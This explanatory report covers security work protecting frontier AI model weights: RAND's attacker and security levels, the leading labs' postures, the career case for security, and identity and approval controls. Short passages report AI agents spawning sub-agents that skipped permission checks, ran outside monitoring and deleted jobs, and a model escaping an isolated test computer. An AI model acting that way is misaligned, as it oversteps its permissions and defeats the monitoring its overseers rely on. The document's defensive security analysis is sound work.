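# Security careers protecting frontier AI

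## What frontier AI security protects, and against whom

Frontier AI security is the work of protecting the most capable general-purpose AI models, and the companies that build them, from theft and sabotage. "Frontier" refers to whatever is most capable at a given time; in late 2026 that includes the models of the American companies OpenAI and Anthropic. The people who do this work are software engineers, investigators, researchers who attack systems with permission, government officers, and staff at the cloud, data-centre and chip companies whose machines the models run on. Much of the work resembles security at a bank or a defence contractor, but the asset is unusual because it is a file of several terabytes that costs a fortune to produce and very little to copy.

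### What there is to steal or damage

That file holds the model weights, the numbers learned in training that determine what the model does. RAND (2024), an American policy research organisation, focused its study *Securing AI Model Weights* on them because they are the product of nearly everything a developer has paid for, including computing power, data and research. RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A competitor would need its own computing power, data and research to reproduce such a model, but a thief with the weights needs only the model's architecture (its internal layout, which the weights may reveal) and enough computing power to run it. RAND put the cost of running it below half a cent per thousand tokens (roughly 750 words) at 2024 prices.

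A company cannot recall a stolen weights file, because the thief can make more copies. While a model runs on its developer's servers, the developer can monitor how people use it, filter requests, suspend accounts and withdraw the model altogether. The developer can do none of this with a stolen copy. Developers also train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but a thief can remove that training, as Thiergart (2025) pointed out in *Security*. Lisa Thiergart co-leads a group of about 40 people from across the industry who are working on defences against the most capable states. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote of models that developers publish deliberately that "once weights are released they cannot be withdrawn" (quoted in eWeek's *Anthropic Denies Supporting Open-Weight AI Ban, Urges Safety Tests*). The same is true of a stolen model, except that nobody decided it was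 safe to publish. RAND counted at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly, citing a Meta language model in 2023 and one from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

Companies also have to guard their algorithmic insights, the techniques and know-how that make AI systems better. These are found in code, documents and people's heads, and their small size makes them harder to protect than weights. A company can slow the theft of a file of several terabytes by capping the rate at which data leaves its network. At 10 megabits a second, for example, a two-terabyte file takes more than 18 days to transfer, which gives someone time to notice. Thiergart noted that an insight may be a couple of lines of code. RAND similarly observed that an engineer can memorize a model's architecture and take it out of the building, and that many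 more people need to know the architecture to do their jobs. RAND left this problem out of its study of weights and has devoted a separate report to it.

Security also protects the integrity of training and deployment, so that the model a company trains and serves is the one it meant to train and serve. An attacker who tampers with the training data, code or weights could make a model worse without the company noticing, or plant behaviour in it that the company never intended. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of AI research. A rival who has already caught up has little need to steal, but could gain a lot by slowing the leader down when progress is fastest.

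She also argued in May 2025 that companies should treat AI models as a new kind of insider. An incident that Anthropic disclosed in August 2026 makes this idea less speculative. According to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a post about that report on the security blog ai.rud.is, an employee gave an AI agent an open-ended task on a computing cluster with very sensitive resources. The agent started other agents that skipped permission checks and ran outside the company's monitoring, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Anthropic believes the agent meant to delete only its own jobs, but it has no monitoring record that would confirm this.

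### Neighbouring fields

"AI security" is also a common name for work with other aims, such as using AI for ordinary cyber defence by finding and fixing flaws in everyone's software. Anthropic's Project Glasswing, a collaboration to secure critical software, is an example. This work matters to protecting models mainly because the same skill at finding flaws could help someone steal a model. In *AI Security Policy*, a July working draft, ekr (2026) judged that AI models are very effective at both finding and exploiting vulnerabilities, and that the current situation favours attackers.

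Preventing misuse by customers is a separate job. Staff look for people who use a model's normal products for hacking, weapons work or other harm. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2026) presents cases of such abuse from December 2025 to August 2026. An incident in April 2026 fell near the boundary between this job and protecting weights. A few contractors at data-labelling firms exploited a flaw to obtain an API key, a credential that lets software send requests to a model. They used it to reach Mythos Preview, then among Anthropic's most capable models, outside their assigned work. Anthropic contained the access within 90 minutes of learning about it, and nobody took any weights, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. If the contractors had taken the weights, Anthropic could not have cut off their access to the model.

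Distillation blurs the line between stealing a model and misusing it. A company queries a rival's model at large scale and trains its own model on the answers, gaining some of the rival's capability without obtaining the weights. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reports that the NSA, CISA and the FBI say China-based AI companies are doing this to American frontier models. RAND counts distillation as a way to steal a model, but much of the defence against it consists of monitoring and limiting what customers receive, which is closer to preventing misuse than to protecting the weights.

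### RAND's scale of attackers and defences

Security people at AI companies and in government mostly discuss these threats using the vocabulary of RAND's 2024 study, *Securing AI Model Weights*. The study drew on published literature and interviews with 32 experts, including eight senior security staff at frontier AI companies, six government information security specialists and two experts on insider threats. It lists 38 attack vectors, which are distinct ways an attacker could advance towards the weights. It generally includes a vector if there was evidence that someone had used it successfully in the real world. It also includes some based on expert testimony, either because most of the experts who commented thought a new method was likely to work or because several vouched for its use in secret operations.

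The vectors fall into nine categories. Four of these, with 15 vectors in total, cover ordinary digital security: running unauthorised code, compromising credentials, undermining the access-control system, and bypassing the main security system altogether. A fifth category holds five vectors specific to AI, including distillation. The remaining 18 vectors, nearly half the list, fall into four categories that RAND places outside digital cybersecurity: unusual access to data or networks (such as eavesdropping), physical access to machines, attacks through suppliers, and human intelligence, which includes bribery, extortion and placing a candidate in a job. A company that hires only network defenders leaves these 18 undefended, because strength against one category does not protect against the others.

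RAND then sorted attacks by operational capacity, a five-level scale of skill and resources (OC1 to OC5). The scale rates the operation rather than the actor behind it. A major intelligence service's standard operations are OC4, and the top states can mount more than a hundred of these a year. An operation is OC5 when the service makes the target a top priority and assigns dedicated teams to it, which even the most capable states do infrequently.

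Each security level, SL1 to SL5, describes a system that can likely withstand the matching class of attacker. Experts scored how feasible each attack vector is for each class, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). Defences against a vector went into the lowest level whose matching attackers scored above 1, and further rounds of expert comment led to adjustments. For example, eight vectors are probably out of reach for attackers below OC4, so defences against them start only at the upper levels.

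| Level | Typical attacker | Typical measure |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | An amateur, or a hacker trying every target at once (OC1) | Multifactor authentication |
| SL2 | A professional hacker making a moderate or untargeted effort (OC2) | Weights stored only on servers, never on staff laptops |
| SL3 | A cybercrime syndicate or a disgruntled employee (OC3) | Staff reach the weights only through software that makes copying hard |
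| SL4 | A state intelligence agency on a standard operation (OC4) | Hardware that caps how fast data can leave the weight store |
| SL5 | A leading cyber power pursuing a top priority (OC5) | Cutting systems off from outside networks ("air-gapping") |

The SL5 measure is an example from Thiergart. The measures for SL1 to SL4 are RAND's, and they are cumulative. A system at SL3 also has every control from SL1 and SL2, so a few gaps are enough to leave a company "not fully" at a level. Staffing requirements also rise with the levels. SL1 requires only a basic ability to respond to incidents, SL2 requires qualified staff to be available at all times, and SL3 requires a larger team with concrete experience of advanced persistent threats, which are long-running and usually state-backed intrusions that few commercial security teams ever face.

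These levels are least certain at the top of the scale, where the concern is theft by states. The experts largely agreed about ordinary digital attacks and weaker attackers, but disagreed much more about physical, supply-chain and human methods, and about what OC4 and OC5 attackers can do. RAND thought that if its estimates were wrong, they plausibly understated the threat, because most advanced operations never become public. Heavy spending on defence does not guarantee security either. In December 2026, US officials suspected hackers tied to China of using an AI-powered hacking tool to breach several government agencies, including sensitive networks that the CIA and FBI use (AsiaOne, *China-linked hackers used AI to breach US agencies, NYT reports*, 2026).

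RAND also wrote that its benchmarks are neither a complete standard nor a compliance regime. Placing a company at SL3 is a judgement, and it matters a good deal who makes it.

### Where the leading companies stand

On 4 December 2026 the *Financial Times* reported security assessments that place both OpenAI and Anthropic at or below SL3. The rating comes from two people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026). Unnamed people's descriptions of reviews are weak evidence on their own, but a named source went further. Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied both companies' security practices, told the newspaper that they are "not even fully at Rand SL-3", well below what protection against China would take. *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps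 Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers* (Mehta, 2026) relays her comments and those of Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser who also led intelligence operations at the National Security Agency. In that account, Neuberger gave no level but said that the labs could do much more and "should frankly be required to do a lot more". She knows RAND's scale well, as one of the experts RAND thanked for contributing to its study.

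An older estimate, from May 2025, was similar. Thiergart judged that most frontier companies were finishing SL2 and getting solidly to SL3, that a few might have begun on parts of SL4, and that some were much lower. She stressed that this was her own estimate and that nobody had stated such levels publicly. Two informal judgements by different people are weak evidence of a trend, but nothing in them suggests that the leading companies rose a full level in the eighteen months between them, while their models became far more valuable to steal.

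Anthropic's protections fall under ASL-3 (AI Safety Level 3), which is easily confused with RAND's SL3 but covers misuse as well as theft. ASL-3 is part of Anthropic's safety framework, which ties dangerous model capabilities to required safeguards. In Appendix 6.4 of its August 2026 risk report, as summarised by ai.rud.is, Anthropic claims protection against cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate espionage. It explicitly excludes sophisticated insiders and nation-state attackers who chain together novel zero-days (flaws the software's maker does not yet know about), and adds that no frontier developer, itself included, currently meets that bar. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz called the exclusion of nation states "No good" in his response to the same appendix, in thezvi's *Anthropic Risk Report*.

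Anthropic drew the same line in more detail in its previous risk report, from February 2026. It excluded state-sponsored programmes that specifically target the company, roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources, and sophisticated insiders, explaining that "defending against such actors requires security investments beyond what we've currently achieved".

A footnote in the February report defines a sophisticated insider as one who has persistent access to systems that process model weights, or who can request temporary access, so an ordinary engineer with the right permissions qualifies. RAND's SL3 is meant to withstand insiders, including disgruntled employees. By Anthropic's own description, its protections cover the criminal-syndicate half of SL3 and only part of the insider half, which closely matches Rosen's "not even fully". This admission deserves more trust than a boast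 would because it goes against the company's interest. It is good evidence about Anthropic but much weaker evidence about its competitors, whose defences Anthropic cannot audit. The rating for OpenAI rests on the newspaper's two sources and on Rosen.

The controls Anthropic does list are recognisably those of RAND's lower and middle levels. Anthropic limits how fast data can leave its network. A second employee must approve access to weights. Staff devices run only approved software, and people with privileged cloud accounts must prove their identity again every hour. ai.rud.is notes that in the August version, Anthropic redacted caveats on six of its ten controls without identifying which six. An outside reader therefore cannot tell how complete the controls are.

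Anthropic expects the problem to get harder, and the August report gives three reasons. First, new computing capacity keeps coming from providers whose security varies, which leaves more to defend. Second, AI capability is improving faster than defences mature, which helps skilled attackers. Third, when a company closes a legitimate route to a model's capability, through stricter customer checks or defences against distillation, stealing the weights becomes more attractive by comparison. The third reason implies that success in preventing misuse makes the weights harder to protect.

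In its Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic set a target of July 2027 for a broad list of security improvements, and in October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres. It has also built prototypes of how its main work would run under extreme security, including while cut off from outside networks, largely to measure how much productivity it would lose. The prototypes did not focus on corresponding physical controls. In May the company doubted that isolated networks were feasible within one to two years, but by October it planned to run some models in isolated environments in the near future. Even so, it wrote that it "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers".

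### Who works on which part

SL3 falls well short of stopping a determined state, and much of the shortfall is in the categories that conventional network defence does not cover. Hiring has begun to reflect this. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reported in November that AI companies are recruiting from US intelligence to counter state espionage. The work divides roughly as follows.

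| Job family | Part of the problem |
|---|---|
| Security engineers inside AI companies | Controlling which people and programs can reach weights, code and training systems, and detecting intruders |
| Insider-risk and counterintelligence staff | Theft, leaks or sabotage by people with legitimate access, and recruitment by foreign services |
| Researchers who combine machine learning and offensive security | Attacks specific to AI, and AI agents as possible insiders |
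| Security staff at cloud, data-centre and chip companies | Physical access, hardware and the supply chain |
| Government and intelligence officers | Knowledge of state attackers, warnings to companies, and security requirements |
| Chief information security officers and other security leaders | Priorities, budgets, and the balance between protection and research speed |

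## The case for security as a high-impact safety career

Since about 2019, some people in AI safety (the effort to prevent catastrophic harm from AI) have argued that protecting frontier AI is among the most useful jobs anyone can take. In *Jobs that can help with the most important century* (Cold Takes, 2023), Holden Karnofsky thought it plausible that one more good person in security helps as much as one more in alignment research, which tries to make AI systems pursue the aims their developers intend. Karnofsky co-founded the grantmaker Open Philanthropy and now works at Anthropic.

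### From a forum post to a priority career path

Zabel and Muehlhauser, both on Open Philanthropy's staff, made an early version of the argument in 2019 in *Information security careers for GCR reduction* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk). They expected states to try to steal the technology of leading AI projects, and thought successful theft would make it more likely that malicious or careless people deploy highly advanced AI first. It would also intensify races in which developers skimp on safety checks, they thought. They were cautious about recommending the career. They estimated that roughly 3 to 15 security specialists focused on GCR reduction were needed at the time, thought it more likely than not that demand would exceed 25 within ten years, and considered more than 75 at least plausible.

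Those forecasts now look low. In his February 2024 talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Ladish recalled that Anthropic's security team in 2022 consisted of him and one colleague, both part-time. By the time of the talk, it had a few dozen people and was due to double. Anthropic alone had created more security jobs in two years than the whole field had offered in 2019, though few of those hired may fit the 2019 definition of a specialist focused on catastrophic risk.

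In January 2023 the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours published a review by Jarrah Bloomfield of security careers at any important organisation, including biology labs and grantmakers as well as AI companies. In April it moved information security onto its list of top recommendations. Its article *Why we’re adding information security to our list of priority career paths* gave several reasons, including that AI companies had told its staff these roles were very important and difficult to fill, and that the skills are in demand elsewhere, so a person who never gets a high-impact job loses little. By March 2025 the claim had become much stronger. 80,000 Hours' *15 expert takes on infosec in the age of AI* opens with Karnofsky on why humanity's future could depend on information security.

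Later versions of this case are more specific about who should do what. *The AI Infrastructure Security Shortlist*, by Abbey Chaver of Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), identifies five neglected problems, based on what she calls a relatively shallow investigation. The newest review, 80,000 Hours' *AI security* (2026), recommends the path mainly to people who already have security experience, whereas in 2019 Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped that people already worried about catastrophic risk would train in security.

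These authors are a small and overlapping group, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. Their work is better read as one argument refined over seven years than as several independent judgements. Zabel, Muehlhauser and Chaver all worked for the funder that Karnofsky co-founded. Ladish gave feedback on the 2019 post and contributed to Bloomfield's review, and the 2026 review thanks both Chaver and Bloomfield.

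The argument has four premises:

1. Theft of a frontier model, or tampering with one, would cause great harm.
2. Security work makes theft and tampering less likely.
3. Few people do this work.
4. One more skilled person changes the outcome.

Even a very large harm is a reason to take a security job only if security work can prevent it and the company would not otherwise have hired someone just as good. A shortage of qualified people matters mainly as evidence that an extra person would make a difference.

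### How much harm theft would do

Much of the harm from a model's theft depends on who ends up with it. Ladish, who heads the nonprofit Palisade Research, argued that people willing to steal a model are unlikely to be careful with it. The model's safeguards wouldn't hold a thief back for long either. His group removed the safety training from Meta's Llama 2 for a few hundred dollars. He also pointed out that most plans for handling highly capable AI depend on a cautious developer. A thief under pressure to catch up might ignore the precautions and train the model further.

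Zabel and Muehlhauser also argued that a company with a comfortable lead will be more willing to spend time on safety checks if it is confident that nobody will steal its technology in the meantime. 80,000 Hours makes the related point that countries can hardly agree to a treaty limiting AI development if they cannot confirm what the others are building and running, and that confirmation requires secure hardware.

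According to the 2026 review, most of the worst outcomes from AI follow from security failures. Its examples are a state that steals weights, terrorists who trick a model into designing a virus, an AI that subverts its own monitoring, and a secret training run that sets off an arms race. Someone who guards weights works to prevent the theft but does little directly about the rest, so such a broad claim makes the case for that job look stronger than it is.

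Theft also matters less if rivals can get much the same capabilities more easily. They can use distillation or download an open-weight model (one whose developer has published the weights). If the best open-weight model trails the frontier by a few months, stealing the frontier model gains a rival those months and perhaps little else.

Still, a few months can matter a lot. In April 2026 Anthropic delayed the release of its Mythos model because the model was so good at finding software flaws, and first gave it to a few partners so they could repair their systems. According to 80,000 Hours, the team behind the Firefox browser fixed more security bugs in its first month with Mythos than in the whole previous year. Anthropic released a public version eight weeks after the announcement. A thief who had the weights in April could have looked for the same flaws while most of them were still unfixed.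 Karnofsky argued more speculatively on Cold Takes that if AI speeds up research enough, developing it a few months early could amount to a technological lead of hundreds of years.

Distillation requires query access, so rivals cannot use it on models that a company has not released. Nor can an attacker use it to plant hidden behaviour in someone else's model or to learn how the developer trained it. That training knowledge is valuable enough that RAND (2026) extended its framework for protecting weights to cover algorithmic insights. The objection considerably weakens the case for guarding models already on sale, but it has much less effect on the case for guarding unreleased models, research secrets and the training process.

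### Whether security can keep determined attackers out

A long record of failure counts against the second premise. In *Information security considerations for AI and the long term future*, Ladish and Heim (2022) wrote that most attempts to secure systems of this complexity have failed, even when the stakes were large, and gave the Manhattan Project as an example. In his 2024 talk, Ladish added the F-35 fighter. The US government had spent more than $50 billion on the aircraft's intellectual property alone and had strong reason to protect it, but Ladish said that China stole many of the designs by breaking into less secure companies in the supply chain and working inwards.

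Karnofsky himself has made the most significant retreat on this point. Anthropic's earlier safety framework implied that the company would protect its weights against state-backed attackers once its models became capable enough. Its leaders thought there was a reasonable chance of this happening within two years. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Karnofsky (2026) saw no plausible way to build such protection in that time without pausing AI development, potentially for years, or restricting the company's models so tightly that the effect would be similar. He took responsibility for having emphasised weight security in the past. He still considers it extremely important, but now has a better sense of how hard it is against the strongest attackers. He also worries that the focus on weights led Anthropic to neglect many small, unglamorous improvements that help against most threats.

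Karnofsky has seen the problem from inside the company and is revising a view for which he was well known, so his judgement deserves weight. But he also led the rewrite of the policy and was defending the removal of a commitment, which gave him a reason to call that commitment unachievable. Still, he agrees with nearly everyone else on the narrow point that a company won't soon be able to stop a state's top-priority operation. RAND says such an operation could involve about a thousand specialists, years of work and a budget of up to $1 billion.

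The best reply is that defence can be useful without being impenetrable. In the comments under Bloomfield's review, a software developer with more than six years in security, partly in the Israeli military, wrote that the goal is to make attacks very costly, since nobody can make them impossible. Ladish explained that cost matters even to states. The most advanced attackers can break into almost any target, but they often rely on zero-days. Finding a new one costs millions of dollars and each use risks exposing it, so they have to choose their targets. Even leading states rarely mount top-priority operations, so a company that can withstand their standard ones can stop most attempts, even if it would lose to the rest.

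Non-state groups also steal from technology companies. Ladish described Lapsus$, a group made up largely of teenagers by his account, which stole source code and the credentials of 71,000 employees from the chipmaker Nvidia. The group got in by deceiving people and needed no advanced hacking tools. Ordinary good security can prevent much of this. Ladish called security one of the most tractable problems in AI safety, because it requires no new science and experts already know how to secure most of the individual parts. He saw money as the obstacle. He guessed that protection against top-priority state attacks would take about a third of an AI company's budget, and he relayed RAND's view that some of the research might take five years. A company would fall behind if it spent this much and its competitors did not.

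Another argument Chaver lists against her own position is that a superintelligent AI, one far more capable than any human, could evade whatever protections people put in place, so the effort should go into alignment instead. Her case for security work is strongest for the period before superintelligence, when AI is already dangerous and nobody has yet solved alignment. Permissions and monitoring could then limit what an untrustworthy AI does, and they would work with many AI designs. It is unclear how long this period would last. According to 80,000 Hours, Mythos escaped from an isolated test computer during its training, using a moderately sophisticated exploit. The incident shows that containment needs better engineers, but also that models are getting better at defeating it. The objection applies mainly to containing AI and less to stopping human thieves, although they will have AI to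 help them as well.

The remaining premise is more modest than the 2025 version. Good security work probably prevents many thefts by criminals, some by insiders, and some by states for whom the model is not a top priority. If a state does make the model its top priority, security may only delay the theft.

### How few people do the work

Chaver estimated that about 120 people have contributed significantly to the problems on her shortlist with catastrophic risk in mind. She put their combined effort at roughly 40 to 60 people working full-time. For the headcount, she listed the organisations working on each problem and estimated how many people at each contribute to relevant projects. She left out work that relies heavily on machine-learning research, such as alignment training.

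| Part of the shortlist | Example of the work | Estimated contributors |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping weights and algorithms confidential | Developing SL5 protections | 30–40 |
| Protecting the integrity of models | Checking where training data came from | 30–50 |
| Authorisation to prevent misuse | Checking customers' identities | 2–10 |
| Verifying how others use computing power | Confirming what a data centre is training | 20–30 |
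| Using AI workers that nobody fully trusts | Giving AI agents narrow permissions | 5–15 |
| Stopping AI that runs without authorisation | Watching computing use inside a company | 1–5 |

She lists confidentiality and integrity as a single item. The ranges add up to between 88 and 150 people, with a midpoint of 119, which matches her total of about 120.

Chaver considers three neighbouring areas important but already fairly well supplied with money, talent and attention: red-teaming AI models (attacking them to find weaknesses in their safeguards), measuring how well models can hack, and securing critical infrastructure such as power grids. She counted 70 to 80 contributors to measuring hacking ability and 150 to 200 to securing critical infrastructure, which alone has more people than her entire shortlist. She expects work on AI-enabled hacking to attract more government money, but doubts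 that anyone outside the AI safety community will work on containing rogue AI.

These numbers are rough. Chaver warned that she had probably missed independent and non-public research, and most security work inside AI companies is non-public. Anthropic's security team alone had a few dozen people in early 2024, so an estimate of 30 to 40 for the whole field of weight protection cannot include many ordinary company staff. Her figures support the claim that few people are developing new protections for frontier AI, but they are little help in estimating how many people guard it day to day, which is surely a much higher number.

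A field can also be small for a bad reason, such as nobody being willing to use its results. Chaver describes a chain in which a policy research organisation defines a problem, a technical organisation builds a solution, and companies adopt it voluntarily or because a standard or law requires it. She finds the policy research organisations the most mature. Outside the AI companies, the technical organisations that should turn their proposals into working products are often missing. She also sees many gaps in adoption and few technical standards that are ready to become law. An engineer who builds one of the missing products therefore has an effect only if somebody buys or mandates it.

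### Who would have had the job otherwise

Zabel and Muehlhauser qualified their claim from the beginning by saying that, to do much good, a new member of a security team has to outperform whoever the company would otherwise have hired or understand the safety problem better. A company will usually fill an open position, so the person who takes the job adds only the difference between their work and what the next candidate would have done.

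Their evidence that the difference is large came from their own experience. Open Philanthropy began looking for a full-time security expert in February 2018 and still had not found one when they wrote. Experienced people could manage large teams elsewhere for six- or seven-figure pay, and the job was unusual in that it involved advising several small organisations as well as the funder. A reader replied that hiring security consultants had been no harder than other hiring. The authors answered that they had also worked with consultants, without success, and needed someone who could think through unusual threats and design protections against them.

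The same dispute arose under Bloomfield's review, where a reader asked why organisations could not hire ordinary security professionals and explain how their needs differed. Bloomfield gave two examples in reply. A company with altruistic aims had hired contractors to reduce the risk of a breach that would stop its work. Although the company explained its motives clearly, the contractors wrote standard policies of the kind that reassure customers, and told staff not to be the reason the company lost a sale. In the second example, the chief information security officer of a large technology company suggested that AI companies buy insurance against a breach. Bloomfield objected that insurance would not stop a foreign state from using a stolen model on its own citizens. The officer first replied that nobody could sue the AI company for that, but then agreed.

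Both stories are plausible, and the insurance one is telling because a company's losses differ from the world's. But they show a lack of context more than a lack of skill, and people can learn context, as the reader also concluded. If good professionals mostly fail to understand the mission, a small consultancy could teach them, and the field would need relatively few specialists. Bloomfield had already pointed to a difficulty that a briefing may not fix, since security is hard to measure and often takes a lot of judgement. On Cold Takes, Karnofsky disagreed that hiring from today's security industry would solve the key problems, because few commercial employers protect something that a state might go all-out to steal.

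Unlike a small funder in 2018, the leading AI companies now pay a lot and offer some of the most interesting problems in the industry. Anthropic recruited Jason Clinton from Google to lead its security team, and AI companies are now hiring from US intelligence agencies. The next-best candidate for a conventional role at such a company is probably very good. A hire is likely to make more difference in a job that would otherwise stay empty for months. 80,000 Hours sees the most acute shortages in infrastructure security, hardware and verification, and among the rare people who combine deep security experience with an understanding of machine learning. The same person could therefore make much more difference in one job than in another at the same company. Bloomfield adds that even a skilled hire may achieve little at an organisation that wants security mainly to satisfy its auditors.

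### Races and concentrated power

Successful security work could still do harm. A company that no longer fears theft may build dangerous systems with more confidence, and a government that controls the only copy of a very powerful model may use it against everyone else. Chaver named concentration of power and the risk of a pre-emptive strike as possible downsides of better security. A state that can steal a rival's AI has a fairly cheap way to keep up, and if it loses that option, sabotage or force may look more attractive. She called these and the other objections reasonable and did not try to answer them fully.

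Bloomfield regarded security as a comparatively safe choice, since the victims of a breach are often people outside the company, and preventing one helps them whatever the company's merits. This argument works well for customer records but less well for the weights of a model that might be dangerous even in its developer's hands. Karnofsky wrote in 2023 that some people think taking a job at an AI company does more harm than good by speeding up AI development, a view he found pretty reasonable. He was discussing roles outside safety and security, but a security team also helps its employer grow when it wins a government contract or reassures an investor.

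Whether security calms a race depends partly on why companies are racing. Those that hurry because they fear others will steal or overtake their work may slow down if they feel safer. But in the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*, Karnofsky rejected the idea that developers race only because they feel forced to. He thought too many of them really want to race. If he is right, protection from theft will slow them less than Zabel and Muehlhauser hoped.

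Security can also slow down the company that takes it most seriously. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, sets out Anthropic's main reason for loosening its framework in February 2026. Anthropic argued that if it slowed down to adopt costly safeguards while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead. This disadvantage is real, though the argument is also convenient for Anthropic. The disadvantage comes mostly from the extreme measures needed against top-priority state attacks and hardly at all from routine controls on who can copy a file.

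None of this shows that frontier security does more harm than good. Letting anyone with a good hacking team steal the most capable models seems worse than leaving them in the control of a few developers, because the larger group includes criminals and hostile states and the smaller group is at least easier to regulate. But that judgement depends on who the developers are, and someone who strongly distrusts a company has a good reason not to protect it. This concern applies less to work on verification, which helps outsiders check what a company or government is doing.

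### An illustrative estimate of one person's effect

The sources contain no estimate of what one security hire achieves. The figures below are invented to illustrate how quickly that effect shrinks.

Suppose a company has a 20% chance of having its model weights stolen in a given year, and ten good hires reduce this to 18%. That is a reduction of 0.2 percentage points per person. If three quarters of the reduction would have happened anyway, because the company would have hired other people who were nearly as good, each person is responsible for 0.05 points. If half of the harm would still have arrived by another route, such as distillation or a comparable open-weight model, each person's contribution falls to 0.025 points a year, equivalent to preventing the full harm of one theft in every 4,000 years of work.

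The next table changes one assumption at a time and leaves the others as they were.

| Assumption | Starting value | Pessimistic value and result | Optimistic value and result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reduction achieved by all ten hires | 2 points | 0.5 points: 0.006 | 4 points: 0.05 |
| Share a replacement would have achieved | 75% | 95%: 0.005 | 25%: 0.075 |
| Share of harm arriving by another route | 50% | 90%: 0.005 | 20%: 0.04 |

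The estimate depends most on the assumption about replacement. Varying it across its plausible range changes the result by a factor of fifteen, compared with about eight for each of the other assumptions. Small errors in it also matter more. If the true replacement share is 85% instead of 75%, the result falls by 40%, whereas the same ten-point error in the share of harm arriving by another route lowers it by only 20%. The factors of fifteen and eight depend on the ranges chosen, and if the team could not reduce theft at all, the other assumptions would not matter. Replacement is also the assumption that a candidate can do most to check, by asking how long the position has been open and who else could fill it.

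The estimate assumes all ten hires have equal impact, although the first security engineer at a company surely achieves more than the tenth. It also omits any harm from helping the company race, and subtracting that harm could make the total negative.

The value of a 0.025-point reduction in risk depends on how much harm a theft would do. If a theft would cost $1 billion, one person prevents an expected loss of $250,000 a year, a decent but unremarkable return on a salary. If it would do $1 trillion in damage to the world, that person prevents an expected loss of $250 million a year. The case for security as an exceptional career, rather than just a useful one, therefore depends on theft costing the world far more than it costs the company.

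## Security engineering inside an AI company

Security engineers write and run most of the software that makes a frontier model harder to steal. The easiest way to understand their jobs is to follow a weights file from the machines that train the model to the ones that run it for customers.

The file containing a model's weights is created on a training cluster, where thousands of specialised chips work on one model for weeks or months. The training program regularly saves a copy of the weights so that a crash does not erase the progress. Researchers load these copies to test the model, train it further or study how it works. When the company releases the model, it sends the finished file to data centres that may belong to several cloud providers, where many machines keep a copy in memory.

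A frontier model's weights are harder to protect than most secrets because they are in constant use. A bank can keep its most important cryptographic keys in a sealed device that uses them without releasing them, because each use takes only a small calculation. A frontier model needs racks of chips, and those chips must have the weights loaded whenever anyone uses the model, so engineers have to protect a huge file while many programs are reading it.

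Anthropic has the best-documented security controls of any AI company. It published *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) when it first applied ASL-3 to a model, Claude Opus 4, and counted more than 100 security controls in all. It considered six types of attack. Four are ways to get in: employees' devices, suppliers, physical intrusion or coercion, and cloud systems. The other two are gaining more access once inside and getting the data out. An outside thief usually has to get in, reach the weights and remove them, so a control at any of these stages can stop the theft.

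### Checking who and what is asking

Identity engineers build the systems that control which people and programs can read the weights. Anthropic's February 2026 job posting, *Staff+ Software Security Engineer*, describes designing how users and programs prove their identity on the training infrastructure, as well as issuing and regularly replacing credentials across several clouds. OpenAI hires engineers to build similar services, including "access brokers", which stand between users and sensitive systems and grant access when someone needs it, and systems that manage encryption keys.

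For employees, the controls are much like a bank's. Anthropic gives people only the permissions their role needs, makes them sign in with physical security keys and ends their sessions after a time. Programs are harder to authenticate because they cannot touch a physical key, and most requests to read model weights come from programs such as training jobs, tests and customer-facing servers. Regularly replacing a program's credentials at least limits how long a stolen credential works.

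Researchers' permissions are also hard to set. An accountant uses roughly the same systems every month, but a researcher may start a new kind of experiment tomorrow and not know in advance which data or models it will need. Engineers can grant broad permissions so that researchers don't have to wait for access, but then a thief who takes over one account can reach a lot.

Anthropic is trying to reduce this conflict. Its *Security Labs Engineer* posting, for staff who run security experiments, includes building prototypes of a system in which internal researchers never have direct access to the raw weights. They would send requests to a service that runs the model and returns the results. This should work well for testing how a model behaves. It is harder for research that examines or changes the weights, since the service would have to support each operation without returning enough information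 to reconstruct them.

AI agents complicate this work because they also act with credentials. Engineers can use logs to trace a misused permission to an employee, but when an agent misuses one, they also need to know which agent acted, who started it and what it was supposed to do. The agents that ran outside Anthropic's monitoring on a sensitive cluster show how easily a company can lose track of them. Good practice is still unsettled. In August 2026, the duties in Anthropic's *Security Engineer, Corporate Security* (2026) included helping to define how a company that increasingly runs on AI agents can do so securely.

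### Approval by a second person

An employee who wants direct access to Anthropic's model weights must sign in with a physical key, give a reason, and get a colleague's approval at the time of the request. The access expires automatically. Anthropic expects this to make theft through a single compromised account less likely. It also leaves security staff with less activity to check for intruders, because few employees have access at any moment.

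The protection gained by requiring a second person's approval depends on that person's judgement. Someone who sees many routine requests may start approving them out of habit, and two people can steal together. The requirement also does little to control programs' access to models, because nobody can approve every time a server loads one, which may happen at any hour as machines restart or demand rises.

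The equivalent protection for programs is control over their code. An engineer who could change the software that handles weights might reach the weights without requesting access. Anthropic therefore requires additional reviews of some changes to its most sensitive code, names a team responsible for critical parts of the code, and makes engineers sign their changes cryptographically so that it can verify who made them.

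Anthropic also uses its model Claude to help review routine changes, especially in less sensitive files, so that the extra checks do not slow engineers down much. But Anthropic says in its safety roadmap that it relies increasingly on its models to write high-stakes code. If similar models write and review the same change, both could miss the same flaw, so the review is less independent than one by a second person.

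### Isolating research and training

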